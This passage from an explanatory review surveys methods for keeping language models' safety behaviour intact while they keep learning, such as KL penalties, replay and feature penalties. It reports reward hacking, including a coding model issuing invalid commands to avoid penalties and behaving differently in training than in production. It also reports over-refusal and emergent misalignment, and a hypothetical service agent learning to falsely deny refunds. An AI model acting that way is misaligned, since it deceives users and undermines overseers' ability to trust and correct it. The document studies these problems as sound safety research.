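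An average score can hide such losses, so Shen and colleagues tracked each test problem separately. The *attained gain* is the rise from a problem's initial success rate to its best so far, and the *unrecovered loss* is the fall from that best to the current rate. The net improvement is the gain minus the loss. On mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 28.2 points and lost 17.5 of them, for a net improvement of 10.7.

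To remedy this, they stored successful responses and kept training on a sample of them, favouring problems the model had recently found hard. The table compares this replay with standard training without a KL penalty. Accuracy is the average single-attempt success rate in per cent, and loss is the unrecovered loss in percentage points.

| Subject and model | Accuracy at start | Final accuracy, standard | Final accuracy, replay | Loss, standard | Loss, replay |
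|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 3B | 15.5 | 23.1 | 25.5 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 12.3 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 23.7 | 34.4 | 41.3 | 17.5 | 4.5 |
| Coding, Qwen3 1.7B | 32.2 | 63.0 | 65.2 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.4 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B | 23.8 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 9.1 | 6.6 |

Replay lowered the attained gain by 1.6 to 6.1 points, but in five of the six cases it reduced the loss by more. It also preserved solutions that the models found only rarely. The Llama model initially solved 60.2% of the mathematics problems at least once in 64 attempts. This share fell to 42.7% after standard training, but only to 57.8% with replay.

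Shen and colleagues then tried a KL penalty towards the starting model, with β at 0.001 and 0.01. On mathematics, both settings reduced the gain, left more unrecovered loss than replay did, and led to lower final accuracy. The penalty preserved existing ability better on coding, where the models could solve 81% to 86% of the problems within 64 attempts before training. The stronger setting kept most of this ability and reduced the loss, but it sharply limited the gain. At three and six times the usual learning rate on mathematics, training without a penalty collapsed. The KL penalty did not reliably prevent this, while training with replay remained stable.

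These results follow from what each method preserves. If a model goes from solving a problem 5% of the time to solving it 80% of the time, a fixed reference pulls it back towards 5%. Replay reinforces only correct answers, no matter when in training the model found them. Shen and colleagues point out that replay is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the stored successes to the current model. Replay is therefore also an output penalty, with a reference that gains new successes as training goes on.

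Both values of β were well below the 0.04 and 0.05 that Luo's and Chen's teams used. A stronger penalty would probably have preserved more of the starting model, but the models would have learned less. The tests also covered only skills with checkable answers. A refusal that the vetted model already gives reliably is more like the coding abilities, which the models had from the start and the penalty mostly preserved. Replaying good conduct instead would require someone to judge which of the agent's new responses were good, and any mistakes would become part of the reference.

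### Combining the two

One compromise is to replace the reference from time to time. According to Shen and colleagues, an earlier project on prolonged reinforcement learning did this and reset the optimizer (the algorithm that sets the size of each training step) at the same time. Replacing the reference leaves more room for learning, but the penalty no longer applies to any drift that came before the replacement.

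A developer could instead use a fixed reference for values and a moving one for skills. The loss would include a penalty for departing from the vetted model on inputs that test values, and another for departing from the latest model on inputs that test skills. In the example with w = 1 and w = 3, adding a fixed penalty of strength μ to the moving one makes the weight settle at (3 + μ)/(1 + μ). The strength of the moving penalty affects only how quickly the weight gets there. In a real network, the two penalties would also conflict wherever a new skill and an old value require different changes to the same parameters.

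Elastic weight consolidation with separate penalties partially tests this idea, since its first anchor stays fixed while later ones accumulate. In the experiment with five shuffles, that anchor helped the network retain the first task, but performance on recent tasks was somewhat worse when training was long. However, every task in the experiment was a skill, and the method treated them all alike.

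*Progress & Compress* separates learning from retention in another way, by using two networks.

1. An "active column" learns the new task without any penalty. It can draw on the features of a second network, the "knowledge base", which stays frozen.
2. The knowledge base then learns to reproduce the active column's outputs by distillation, while a single decaying weight penalty protects what it already knows.
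3. The cycle repeats for the next task.

This made learning much easier. After training on one to five other Atari games, the active column scored 25% to 29% higher on a new game than a network trained on that game alone, if it started each game with fresh weights. A single network with elastic weight consolidation scored only about half as high as the dedicated network. On the 50 alphabets, the knowledge base reached 82.8% after five passes, compared with 79.2% for the decaying penalty alone.

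The knowledge base is still a moving reference, so it gradually loses its earliest contents. In the second step, a developer could add a penalty for moving away from the vetted model, and test the updated knowledge base before releasing it. This would leave the active column free to learn. Schwarz and colleagues did not try this, and neither they nor Shen and colleagues tested a fixed reference for values alongside a moving one for skills.

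## Tests on refusals and emergent misalignment

Most of the evidence so far concerns skills, such as naming birds or solving math problems. Several teams have instead treated a language model's safety training as the old task and tested whether the same methods preserve it.

### Safety training as the old task

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, studied services that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. They first trained LLaMA2-7B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, film-review sentences or programming tasks. To test the result, they sent it harmful requests from three test sets and measured the attack success rate, the share of those requests it fulfilled.

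The table gives results for mathematics and programming, in per cent. A-GEM stores old examples and removes the part of any update that would increase the loss on them.

| Method | Mathematics: attack success | Mathematics: accuracy | Programming: attack success | Programming: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
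| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |

The model fulfilled two thirds of the harmful requests after plain fine-tuning on the mathematics problems, even though those problems contain nothing harmful. Dark Experience Replay prevented nearly all of this compliance with 250 stored safety examples, but lowered mathematics accuracy by 2.8 points. Learning without Forgetting stored no examples and lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

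Elastic weight consolidation did worst. After training on mathematics, it left most of the damage to refusals in place. After training on programming, it protected refusals better but cut accuracy on the new task by more than half. This may be partly because it gives weak protection to confident behaviour, such as refusals of blatant requests. A poorly chosen penalty strength could also produce these results.

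The method that Alssum and colleagues call Learning without Forgetting penalizes the squared distance between the two models' last hidden states (their final internal features), which makes it closer to Less Forgetting Learning than to Li and Hoiem's original Learning without Forgetting. This penalty weights small departures differently from a KL divergence between outputs, so these figures are weak evidence of how a penalty on output probabilities would have performed.

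Replay also made the model refuse too much. Alssum and colleagues measured over-refusal, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that a model turns down, after fine-tuning on mathematics data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. The model trained with Dark Experience Replay refused 14.4% of these requests, and the one trained with Learning without Forgetting refused 3.0%. The unprotected model refused 1.3% but fulfilled 76.7% of the harmful requests. The replay memory held only harmful requests paired with refusals, which probably contributed to the over-refusal.

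### Harmful examples in the new data

Customers may upload harmful examples, deliberately or not. The table shows the attack success rate (in per cent) after mathematics fine-tuning as the share of harmful examples in the data grows.

| Harmful share of the data | Plain fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Dark Experience Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.0 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 76.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
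| 20% | 83.3 | 55.6 | 3.5 |
| 30% | 84.8 | 59.9 | 4.8 |

Learning without Forgetting collapsed between 10% and 20%, while replay did not. Alssum and colleagues attribute the collapse to the growing mismatch between the new data and the data used to train the reference model. Another possible cause is that the penalty compares the two models on the harmful answers in the training data, and a reference model given the first half of such an answer may continue it. Dark Experience Replay compares the models on refusals instead.

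The figures for Learning without Forgetting at 10% need checking. Its attack success rates are the same with and without harmful examples on all three tasks (2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%), and so is its accuracy on mathematics and film reviews. No other method shows this match, which would be very unlikely in separate training runs on different data. The paper also gives the rate on clean mathematics data as 2.8% in one place. If the results of the clean runs were copied by mistake, the true rate at 10% could be much higher and the collapse less sudden. The low over-refusal figure also comes from the 10% setting.

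Replay's advantage held on two other models. After mathematics fine-tuning, the attack success rate on Mistral-7B was 12.5% with Learning without Forgetting and 7.1% with Dark Experience Replay. Learning without Forgetting also lowered mathematics accuracy from 49.8% to 36.6%, while replay lowered it by only 1.6 points.

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined a KL penalty on safety prompts with "gradient surgery". A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would increase a loss fastest, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

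1. Calculate the gradient g of the loss on the customer's data.
2. Calculate the gradient a of D(reference‖updated) on a batch of safety prompts.
3. If g · a is negative, lowering the customer's loss would increase the safety loss. In that case, replace g with g − (g · a/‖a‖²)a, which removes the conflicting part.
4. Update the parameters using g + ρa, where ρ is the penalty strength.

The projection in the third step is the one A-GEM uses. With A-GEM, the attack success rate rose to 16.6% when a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, perhaps because A-GEM only blocks updates that conflict with the stored examples. SafeGrad also pulls the model back towards the reference model at every training step.

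Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to classify film reviews, with harmful examples making up 5% to 25% of the data. At 25%, the model gave unsafe responses to 53.8% of harmful prompts after plain fine-tuning and to 37.5% when the training data also included 100 ordinary refusals. SafeGrad kept the rate at 4.2% and lost almost no accuracy on the reviews. With ten safety examples and 10% of the data harmful, the rate was 4.6% for the KL version and 31.5% for a version that trained on written refusals. The richer targets helped most when there were few examples, as the recorded logits did in Buzzega and colleagues' experiments.

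The method used nearly four times as much GPU memory-time as plain fine-tuning, partly because it ran a separate reference model. Yi and colleagues measured only unsafe responses and accuracy on the customer's task, so over-refusal could have increased without affecting either score.

### Copying a reference model or teaching it to refuse

Dark Experience Replay trains a model to reproduce the reference model's logits, whereas ordinary replay trains it on written answers. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) compared the two methods on the same 500 stored prompts, 350 harmful and 150 harmless. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code generation, German summarization and science questions in turn. The logits always came from the original model, so this was a small test of holding a model to a fixed reference on safety while letting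 its skills change freely.

Fine-tuning on the tasks alone made both models less safe, and how much less safe depended heavily on which task came last. The changes from the original Mistral model, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Training on the stored prompts | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Written refusals and answers | −51.1 | +53.4 |
| The original model's logits | −5.4 | +5.1 |

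Written refusals made the model much safer than the original but also far more likely to reject harmless requests. Matching the logits kept it close to the original on both measures. Llama showed the same pattern. The original Mistral model must have fulfilled more than half of the harmful requests for a drop of 51.1 points to be possible, so anchoring mostly preserved an unsafe model. The researchers included only harmful prompts that the original model refused, yet the logits from those refusals did little to improve its answers to other harmful requests.

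Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tracked the "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. In Mistral, matching the logits kept this direction closer to the original than training on written refusals did. Training on written refusals still led to safer behaviour, so how well the direction was preserved was not a reliable measure of Mistral's safety.

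Developers who release a model's weights rarely release its safety data, so anyone fine-tuning the model needs a substitute. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had the model write its own safety prompts and answers. They filtered the prompts, used a second model to find unsafe answers, and revised those answers instead of deleting them. These examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data. Averaged over five tasks, harmful responses fell from 6.3% with plain fine-tuning to 0.6% for Llama 3, and from 45.5% to 13.7% for Mistral. For OLMo 2, whose original safety data is public, the rate was about the same with generated data (0.5%) as with the original data (0.6%).

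The choice of substitute matters. Replaying BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, raised Llama 3's rate of harmful responses to 31.6%, five times the rate without replay.

Fang and colleagues justify generated data by splitting its divergence from the original safety data into two parts:

D(original‖generated) = D(original prompts‖generated prompts) + average D(original answers‖model's answers).

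They argue that both parts are small, the first because the generated prompts resemble the original ones in meaning. But the first part is infinite if the model never generates some kind of prompt that the original data contained, however similar the rest are. If that kind is rare, its absence would barely change an average similarity score.

### A KL penalty against emergent misalignment

Forgetting refusals is a fairly narrow failure, whereas emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. In the original experiments, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to everyday questions, including suggestions of self-harm.

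Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a penalty could prevent this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. The KL penalty compared the model with its original version only on these harmful examples. They also tried LDIFS, the penalty on features at several depths, and interleaving, which mixes harmless questions and good answers into the training data. Their best version of interleaving used examples to which the original model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did, and left out refusals.

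They then asked the model eight general questions, each in three formats, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to the general questions ("broad") and to new questions like those used in training ("narrow").

| Training data | No defence: broad / narrow | KL penalty: broad / narrow | Selected safe data (5%): broad / narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
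| Legal | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.3 / 18.2 |
| Code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 0.3 / 52.8 |

The KL penalty cut broad misalignment by at least 90% on every dataset. Results were similar on a 32-billion-parameter model, where misalignment on the legal dataset fell from 40.8% to 5.8%. Each number comes from a single run, and elsewhere the paper gives 3.0% for the same legal setting on the smaller model, so small differences mean little.

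Kaczér and colleagues treat the reduction in narrow misbehaviour as a drawback, because a customer's data should still have its intended effect. A developer who wants to keep an agent's values stable would want that reduction. Interleaving did not reduce the narrow misbehaviour at all, so an agent protected this way could answer general questions well and still give bad medical advice.

With LDIFS, broad misalignment stayed at 26.8% on the legal data and 20.2% on the medical data. Narrow misbehaviour also hardly changed at any of five penalty strengths spanning a factor of 100, so the penalty was probably too weak to constrain training. This makes the result poor evidence against feature matching in general, especially since Alssum and colleagues preserved refusals by matching hidden states.

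In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) had much more success by penalizing only a few features. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a misaligned version of itself and looked for features that could cause misalignment when amplified and repair it when suppressed. During fine-tuning, they penalized the model only when these features went further in the harmful direction than in the original model. Across six kinds of harmful data, broad misalignment fell by 93% on average, while performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. However, finding the features required a misaligned model, which a developer can produce only for a failure they already know about.

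Emergent misalignment varies considerably between models and datasets. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the new task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once, but largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Some of the benefit of interleaving could therefore come from superficial features of the added text.

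### What the penalty stopped the model from learning

To test how much these methods hinder harmless learning, Kaczér and colleagues made up arithmetic problems in which the symbols had new meanings. In one version, plus and times swapped roles, so that 4 + 2 = 8. Plain fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on three such versions. With the KL penalty, accuracy was 0% or 1%, although the penalty did no harm on ordinary arithmetic. Interleaving barely affected learning on any version.

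The failure is more complete than expected from a penalty strength of 0.1. Suppose the reference model is certain of the ordinary answer, and training minimizes −ln p + 0.1 × D(reference‖updated), where p is the probability of the new answer. The minimum is at p = 1/1.1, or about 91%, so the model should still have learned the new rules. Training made only one pass through the data and may have ended too soon, or the code may have scaled the two terms differently.

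The KL penalty did not prevent the model from learning to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model scored 0%, plain fine-tuning reached 41.6%, and fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached 44.6%. The answers in this test are copied from a supplied text, so the reference model may already have given them a reasonable probability. Redefined arithmetic requires answers to which the reference model assigns almost no probability. Most new work for an agent is probably more like the Faroese test, but an agent may also encounter a changed rule or a tool whose commands have new meanings.

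The strength of the penalty (β) also mattered in reinforcement learning. Without a penalty, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% on school mathematics. It reached 87.7% with β at 0.1 and 78.3% with β at 0.3, but fell to 61.3%, below its starting point, with β at 1.0. Mixing in batches of safe examples (5%) gave a score of 91.3%.

### Why a penalty on narrow inputs protected other behaviour

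An output penalty can protect behaviour beyond the inputs it is computed on, so a penalty computed on legal questions can also affect answers about everyday life. In Kaczér and colleagues' results, broad misalignment fell by more than nine tenths even though the general questions never appeared in training.

One reason is that the model learned less of the harmful behaviour. But the results on medical data at different penalty strengths show that this explains only part of the effect.

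| Penalty strength λ | Broad misalignment (%) | Narrow misalignment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| 0.01 | 15.4 | 53.4 |
| 0.03 | 10.3 | 52.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

With a penalty strength of 0.03, the model gave as much bad medical advice as it did without a penalty, but broad misalignment fell by half. On the code data, a strength of 0.01 reduced broad misalignment from 4.0% to 1.1% without reducing the amount of insecure code.

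A model can fit harmful medical data either by learning to give bad medical advice or by becoming harmful in general. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that the general solution is easier to reach because it requires a smaller change in the parameters and is more stable. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's results suggest that it also depends on a few shared features. Changing those features would probably also affect many tokens in the medical answers, including ones that don't need to change for the advice to be bad. The KL penalty discourages those extra changes, which would favour the narrow solution. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

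If this is right, what a penalty protects depends both on which inputs a developer includes and on which other behaviours share internal causes with the model's responses to those inputs. A general shift in character would affect responses to almost any input, so even a penalty on a narrow set of inputs could limit it. But a change confined to one rare situation, such as a response to a particular trigger phrase, might not alter other responses, in which case a penalty on other inputs would not prevent it.

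Results from harmless fine-tuning are mixed. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three models in four successive stages: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over the four stages.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | KL penalty | Elastic weight consolidation | Sample selection |
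|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 33.5 | 17.4 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 43.6 | 40.2 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 17.8 | 14.1 | 6.0 |

A KL penalty towards the original aligned model made almost no difference. Elastic weight consolidation helped considerably on Qwen2.5 but little on the other models. On a second set of attacks against Llama, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning (31.0% against 27.8%). Bach and colleagues' own method, sample selection, trains only on examples with a moderate gradient and skips those that would change the model most. Many of the skipped examples have very short answers, whereas an aligned model normally gives longer ones.

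A weak penalty could explain the KL result, since Kaczér's weakest setting also left most of the misalignment in place. The training data may matter too. Examples of harmful advice conflict with the model's values, so a penalty on those examples directly opposes the harmful change. Mathematics training may weaken refusals through changes that hardly affect the answers to mathematics problems, and a penalty on those problems would then do little to prevent them. But Alssum and colleagues preserved refusals with a penalty on harmless mathematics data alone, so such data can sometimes be enough, at least when the penalty applies to hidden states and the model learns a single new task.

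### How long the protection lasts

Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues suppressed emergent misalignment with a KL penalty, but the misalignment spread again after a small amount of training without the penalty. This would be expected if the general solution remains the easier one. A developer who applied the penalty during one update but not the next could lose most of the benefit.

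Misalignment can also return while a penalty is still active. Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized selected features, but with longer training the model became broadly misaligned again, apparently by using other features or layers in place of the penalized ones. A penalty on outputs is harder to get around in this way, at least on the inputs where it applies, because it doesn't depend on how the model produces those outputs.

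Evidence on a different problem, subliminal learning, is more encouraging. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they seem unrelated to it. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026, *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*) instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal, had it solve mathematics problems, and deleted every solution that mentioned the animal. They then trained copies of the original model on the remaining solutions. Across five models, the probability of naming the teacher's animal as a favourite rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points.

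Their remedy, "liminal training", applies a KL penalty at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then reduces it steadily to zero. With this training, the animal's probability rose by only 0.9 points, while the average gain in mathematics was almost the same (22.2 points instead of 23.0).

In another experiment, the teacher wrote its solutions in French, and the researchers measured how often the student answered English questions in French. This trait was plainly visible in the training data. The table compares the penalty schedules by the share of responses in French, averaged over all of training.

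| Penalty schedule | French responses (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 59.1 |
| First pass only | 7.3 | 56.4 |
| Full strength, then declining | 5.5 | 51.8 |
| Constant | 4.3 | 38.2 |
| Last pass only | 39.1 | 42.0 |

The original model answered in French 5.5% of the time and scored 29.3% on mathematics. A penalty on the first pass alone kept French answers rare through two more passes without a penalty. If the measurements were evenly spaced and the rate of French answers stayed at 5.5% during the first pass, it averaged about 8% over the later passes. An early penalty may therefore steer a model towards a solution that it keeps, at least while it continues to train on the same data.

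The averages put the last-pass schedule at a disadvantage because they include two passes in which it applied no penalty. Its low mathematics score is better evidence that a late penalty works poorly. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to transmit misalignment subliminally but could not do it reliably, so their results cover only preferences and style. A habit of answering in French may not return as easily as general misalignment does, and the studies used different data and models. Soligo's result is the closer precedent for an agent's values.

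## What the results imply for an agent that learns after deployment

The case for reference anchoring rests on an inference with three premises:

1. An agent's values show in its behaviour.
2. An update that changes the values also changes behaviour on inputs that developers can check.
3. A penalty on changes in that behaviour keeps them small.

If all three hold, the values persist while the agent learns. The experiments on forgetting mostly test whether a penalty keeps changes small, and it often does when its inputs resemble the situations that matter. They provide much less evidence about the link between behaviour and values, because behaviour is the only thing to preserve in a benchmark task.

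An online shop's customer-service agent, for example, might keep learning after release. In its developers' tests, it answers truthfully 99% of the time when customers ask whether they are due a refund. It then trains on live conversations, earning a reward of 1 if the ticket closes that day and 0 if it doesn't. An honest "yes" starts a refund process, and 60% of those tickets close the same day, compared with 90% after a false denial. A false denial therefore earns 0.3 more reward on average, although nobody meant to reward lying.

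### Values have no labelled test set

Unlike a bird classifier's accuracy, an agent's honesty can't be checked against a test set with correct labels, and it covers what the agent omits or implies as well as what it states. The lack of labels is a bigger problem for vetting than for training. An output penalty needs no labels, but someone has to judge whether the reference model's answers were honest. Someone also has to interpret later changes. If the shop extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, the agent's answers should change, and the KL divergence rises just as it would for a lie.

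An average score can hide a large loss here too. When Kumar and colleagues trained vision-language models on one subject at a time, scores on a test of counting objects fell by up to 67% of their original value. The average over ten benchmarks hardly showed this, because other scores rose in the same runs. They therefore propose a "worst-k curve", which plots the average change over the k benchmarks that lost most, starting at k = 1. A developer tracking an agent's values could plot the same curve for tests of honesty, refusals and acceptance of correction, so that an improvement in one doesn't hide a large drop in another.

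### The decisive situation may be missing

Suppose a product recall requires the shop to refund customers without a receipt. No such case appeared in vetting or in the live tickets, so an output penalty would not cover it directly. The agent's honesty on ordinary refund questions would have to carry over to these customers.

The best evidence that protection can extend this far comes from an experiment with random tokens. Kumar and colleagues ran the reference model on 1,280 sequences of 2,048 random tokens. At each position they recorded the average embedding of its predicted next token (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token in the model). During training they penalized the squared distance between the recorded averages and the current ones, with more weight at positions where the reference model's prediction was spread over a few plausible tokens.

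Across three subjects and three model sizes, the method's largest loss on any benchmark ranged from 0.1% to 9.1% of the score. Every rival method tested on all nine combinations lost at least 36% on some benchmark. In one comparison, the worst loss was 3.5% with random tokens and 14.1% with a curated set of real inputs. The curated set covered reading text in pictures and protected that skill, but it didn't cover or protect understanding diagrams.

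This result is surprising because random tokens never form a customer's question. In Kumar and colleagues' explanation, an input helps protect an ability if the parameter changes that would damage the ability also disturb the model's outputs on that input. Many kinds of parameter change disturb the outputs on random sequences, so these sequences are good at limiting collateral damage. The same theory predicts that abilities close to the new task need real examples. Random tokens might therefore help with the recall, but probably not with ordinary refund questions, where the new reward applies directly. All of these tests measured skills, so nobody knows whether honesty would behave the same way.

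### Experience may reward the wrong behaviour

The shop's reward favours the change that the developers want to prevent, and better memory of the old behaviour doesn't remove that incentive. A network trained on birds, by contrast, isn't rewarded for forgetting teapots.

Some commercial agents already learn after deployment. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor updates its coding model from users' reactions, as often as every five hours. The developers originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool. The model then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided the negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team fixed both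 problems by changing the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use because real users want working results. This is reasonable for code, since broken code fails visibly, but much less so for refunds, where a customer who believes a false denial goes away and the ticket closes.

An output penalty on live tickets would discourage false refund answers, but for any given β, a large enough reward can outweigh it. The table applies the formula for the optimum to the shop, comparing these false answers with a useful new habit, such as sending a returns label unasked. Each behavior earns a reward 0.3 higher than its alternative.

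| β | False refund answers (1% at release) | Useful new habit (10% at release) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 98% |

No single β gives a good result in both columns. A developer who could reliably identify refund conversations could set β to 0.4 for those and 0.05 for the rest, which would keep false answers near 2% and still let the agent learn the useful habit. But the developer would have to know in advance that the reward and the value conflict in refund conversations.

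A weight penalty would protect honesty in the vetted refund conversations, and the shop could delete those conversations after computing the Fisher values. But the penalty protects confident behaviour poorly. If the choice between truth and lie depends on one logit and the penalty strength is 0.1, the KL penalty keeps 83% of refund answers honest at the optimum, while the quadratic approximation behind elastic weight consolidation keeps only about 3% honest.

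Replay would mix approved refund conversations into each update. It trains the agent towards the correct answer, so it can also repair the 1% of cases that the reference model got wrong. But the agent would still be rewarded for denials on live tickets, and it could learn to be honest only in conversations that look like the stored ones. In the experiments on refusals, a memory containing only harmful requests made models refuse harmless ones. Similarly, a memory containing only valid refund claims could teach the agent to grant invalid ones.

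### The same answers for different reasons

An agent might tell the truth about refunds because its training made it honest, or because it has learned which conversations the developers check. Either kind of agent gives the same answers in the checked conversations, so an output penalty computed on them is zero for both. Dhar and colleagues' image classifier had the same problem on a small scale, since it recognized a telephone from the wrong part of the picture.

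If the new work is neutral, an agent that starts with the vetted model's reasons will plausibly keep them, because the penalty gives it no cause to acquire new ones. In the shop, however, the most profitable policy is to be honest where the penalty applies and lie elsewhere, so training favours any cue that separates the two. Models can pick up such cues. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor reports that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and behaves differently in training than in production. Computing the penalty on a random sample of live tickets would be safer than using a fixed set of written tests, because the agent would have no cue for when the penalty applies.

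Reading the agent's reasoning is only a partial check for forgetting. In Kumar and colleagues' most severe case of forgetting, the models kept writing fluent, well-organized reasoning that no longer matched the picture. They counted objects that weren't there, took shortcuts or stopped verifying their answers.

### Faults in the reference model

Mitigating forgetting preserves a reference model's faults along with its strengths, so "forgetting mitigation is not safety alignment", as Kumar and colleagues put it. If the vetted agent misstates the refund rules for one product, anchoring helps preserve the mistake. If it behaved well in vetting only because it recognized the tests, anchoring helps preserve that disposition too.

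The penalty also makes faults harder to correct. With β at 0.1, a true answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time needs 0.46 of extra reward to be given 50% of the time.

Some of an agent's values should also change after release. Behdin and colleagues list new regulations, revised safety constraints and shifting priorities among the reasons its goals may legitimately change. Chen and colleagues represent this as a loss for current preferences plus a penalty for moving away from earlier aligned policies. A developer therefore needs a way to replace the reference model deliberately, vet each replacement, and keep the model fixed in between.

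### Pathways that anchoring may not reach

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) identifies three ways an agent's values could change after deployment. Anchoring is much more relevant to some of these than to others.

Developers lose control over how the agent generalizes, because deployment supplies training data that nobody selected with alignment in mind. The shop's reward is an example. Anchoring addresses this pathway most directly. The problem can arise without harmful data. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that had trained themselves on coding problems they made up, and found all of them less safe afterwards. Safety declined gradually in two models tracked over 200 training steps. A computer-use agent that chose its own practice tasks lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and its caution about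 phishing sites.

An agent may also reason about its objectives and revise them, for instance by concluding that its separate values are all instances of one simpler principle. The essay calls this value systematization. If training then writes the conclusion into the weights, a penalty resists the change wherever it alters the answers on the chosen inputs. But the vetted model might reach the same conclusion given the same reasoning, in which case their answers don't differ and the penalty is zero.

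The third pathway is memetic spread, in which goals pass between copies of an agent through shared memories or shared training. A penalty on a shared weight update covers every copy that receives the update, but it does nothing about goals that spread through notes one copy writes and the others read.

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, work through three rounds of software problems and write down the strategies it had learned. Its weights never changed, but with those strategies in its context, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

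They also gave leading models of 2025 made-up records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of the cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with the best record of success, at the expense of the user or the company. One service agent offered refunds that nobody had asked for, because earlier refunds had earned good ratings. The shop's agent could learn to deny refunds from a note that denials close tickets faster.

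Anchoring the weights keeps the agent's response to a given input roughly constant, but a memory changes the input. A developer could still give the same customer message to the agent with its memories and to the vetted model without them, and measure how much their responses differ. This measure would work better as an alarm than as a penalty, because useful memories, such as a customer's order history, would also increase the difference.

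The essay also warns that safety training loses its "last-mover advantage" when an agent keeps learning after deployment. At present, safety training can come after everything else a model learns, but such an agent will always go on to learn more. Anchoring partly restores the advantage by adding a safety term to every update.

### Continual learning as a service

*CLaaS*, short for "continual learning as a service" (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), presents a prototype system that updates an agent's weights while the agent works.

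1. The agent handles requests through an ordinary chat interface, and the system stores each conversation with its reward in a replay buffer of up to 512 examples.
2. Once the buffer holds at least 32 examples, a separate process samples from it and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights. The original weights stay frozen.
3. The system loads the new adapter into the running agent.
4. It deletes the oldest examples when the buffer is full, and any example that has been there for more than 25 or 50 updates, depending on the training algorithm.

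The test of the system used Qwen3-8B, which had to follow several rules while another model tried to make it break them. The attacker had up to three messages per scenario and adapted to the results. The agent faced 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. The table gives the agent's final success rate over all groups and its forgetting, which is the average drop from its best score on an earlier group. Both are in percentage points, averaged over nine trials.

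| Method | Final success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2 | – |
| Past feedback in the prompt | 24.1 | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ (reinforcement learning) | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 49.0 | 5.4 |
| Self-distillation | 75.2 | 4.2 |

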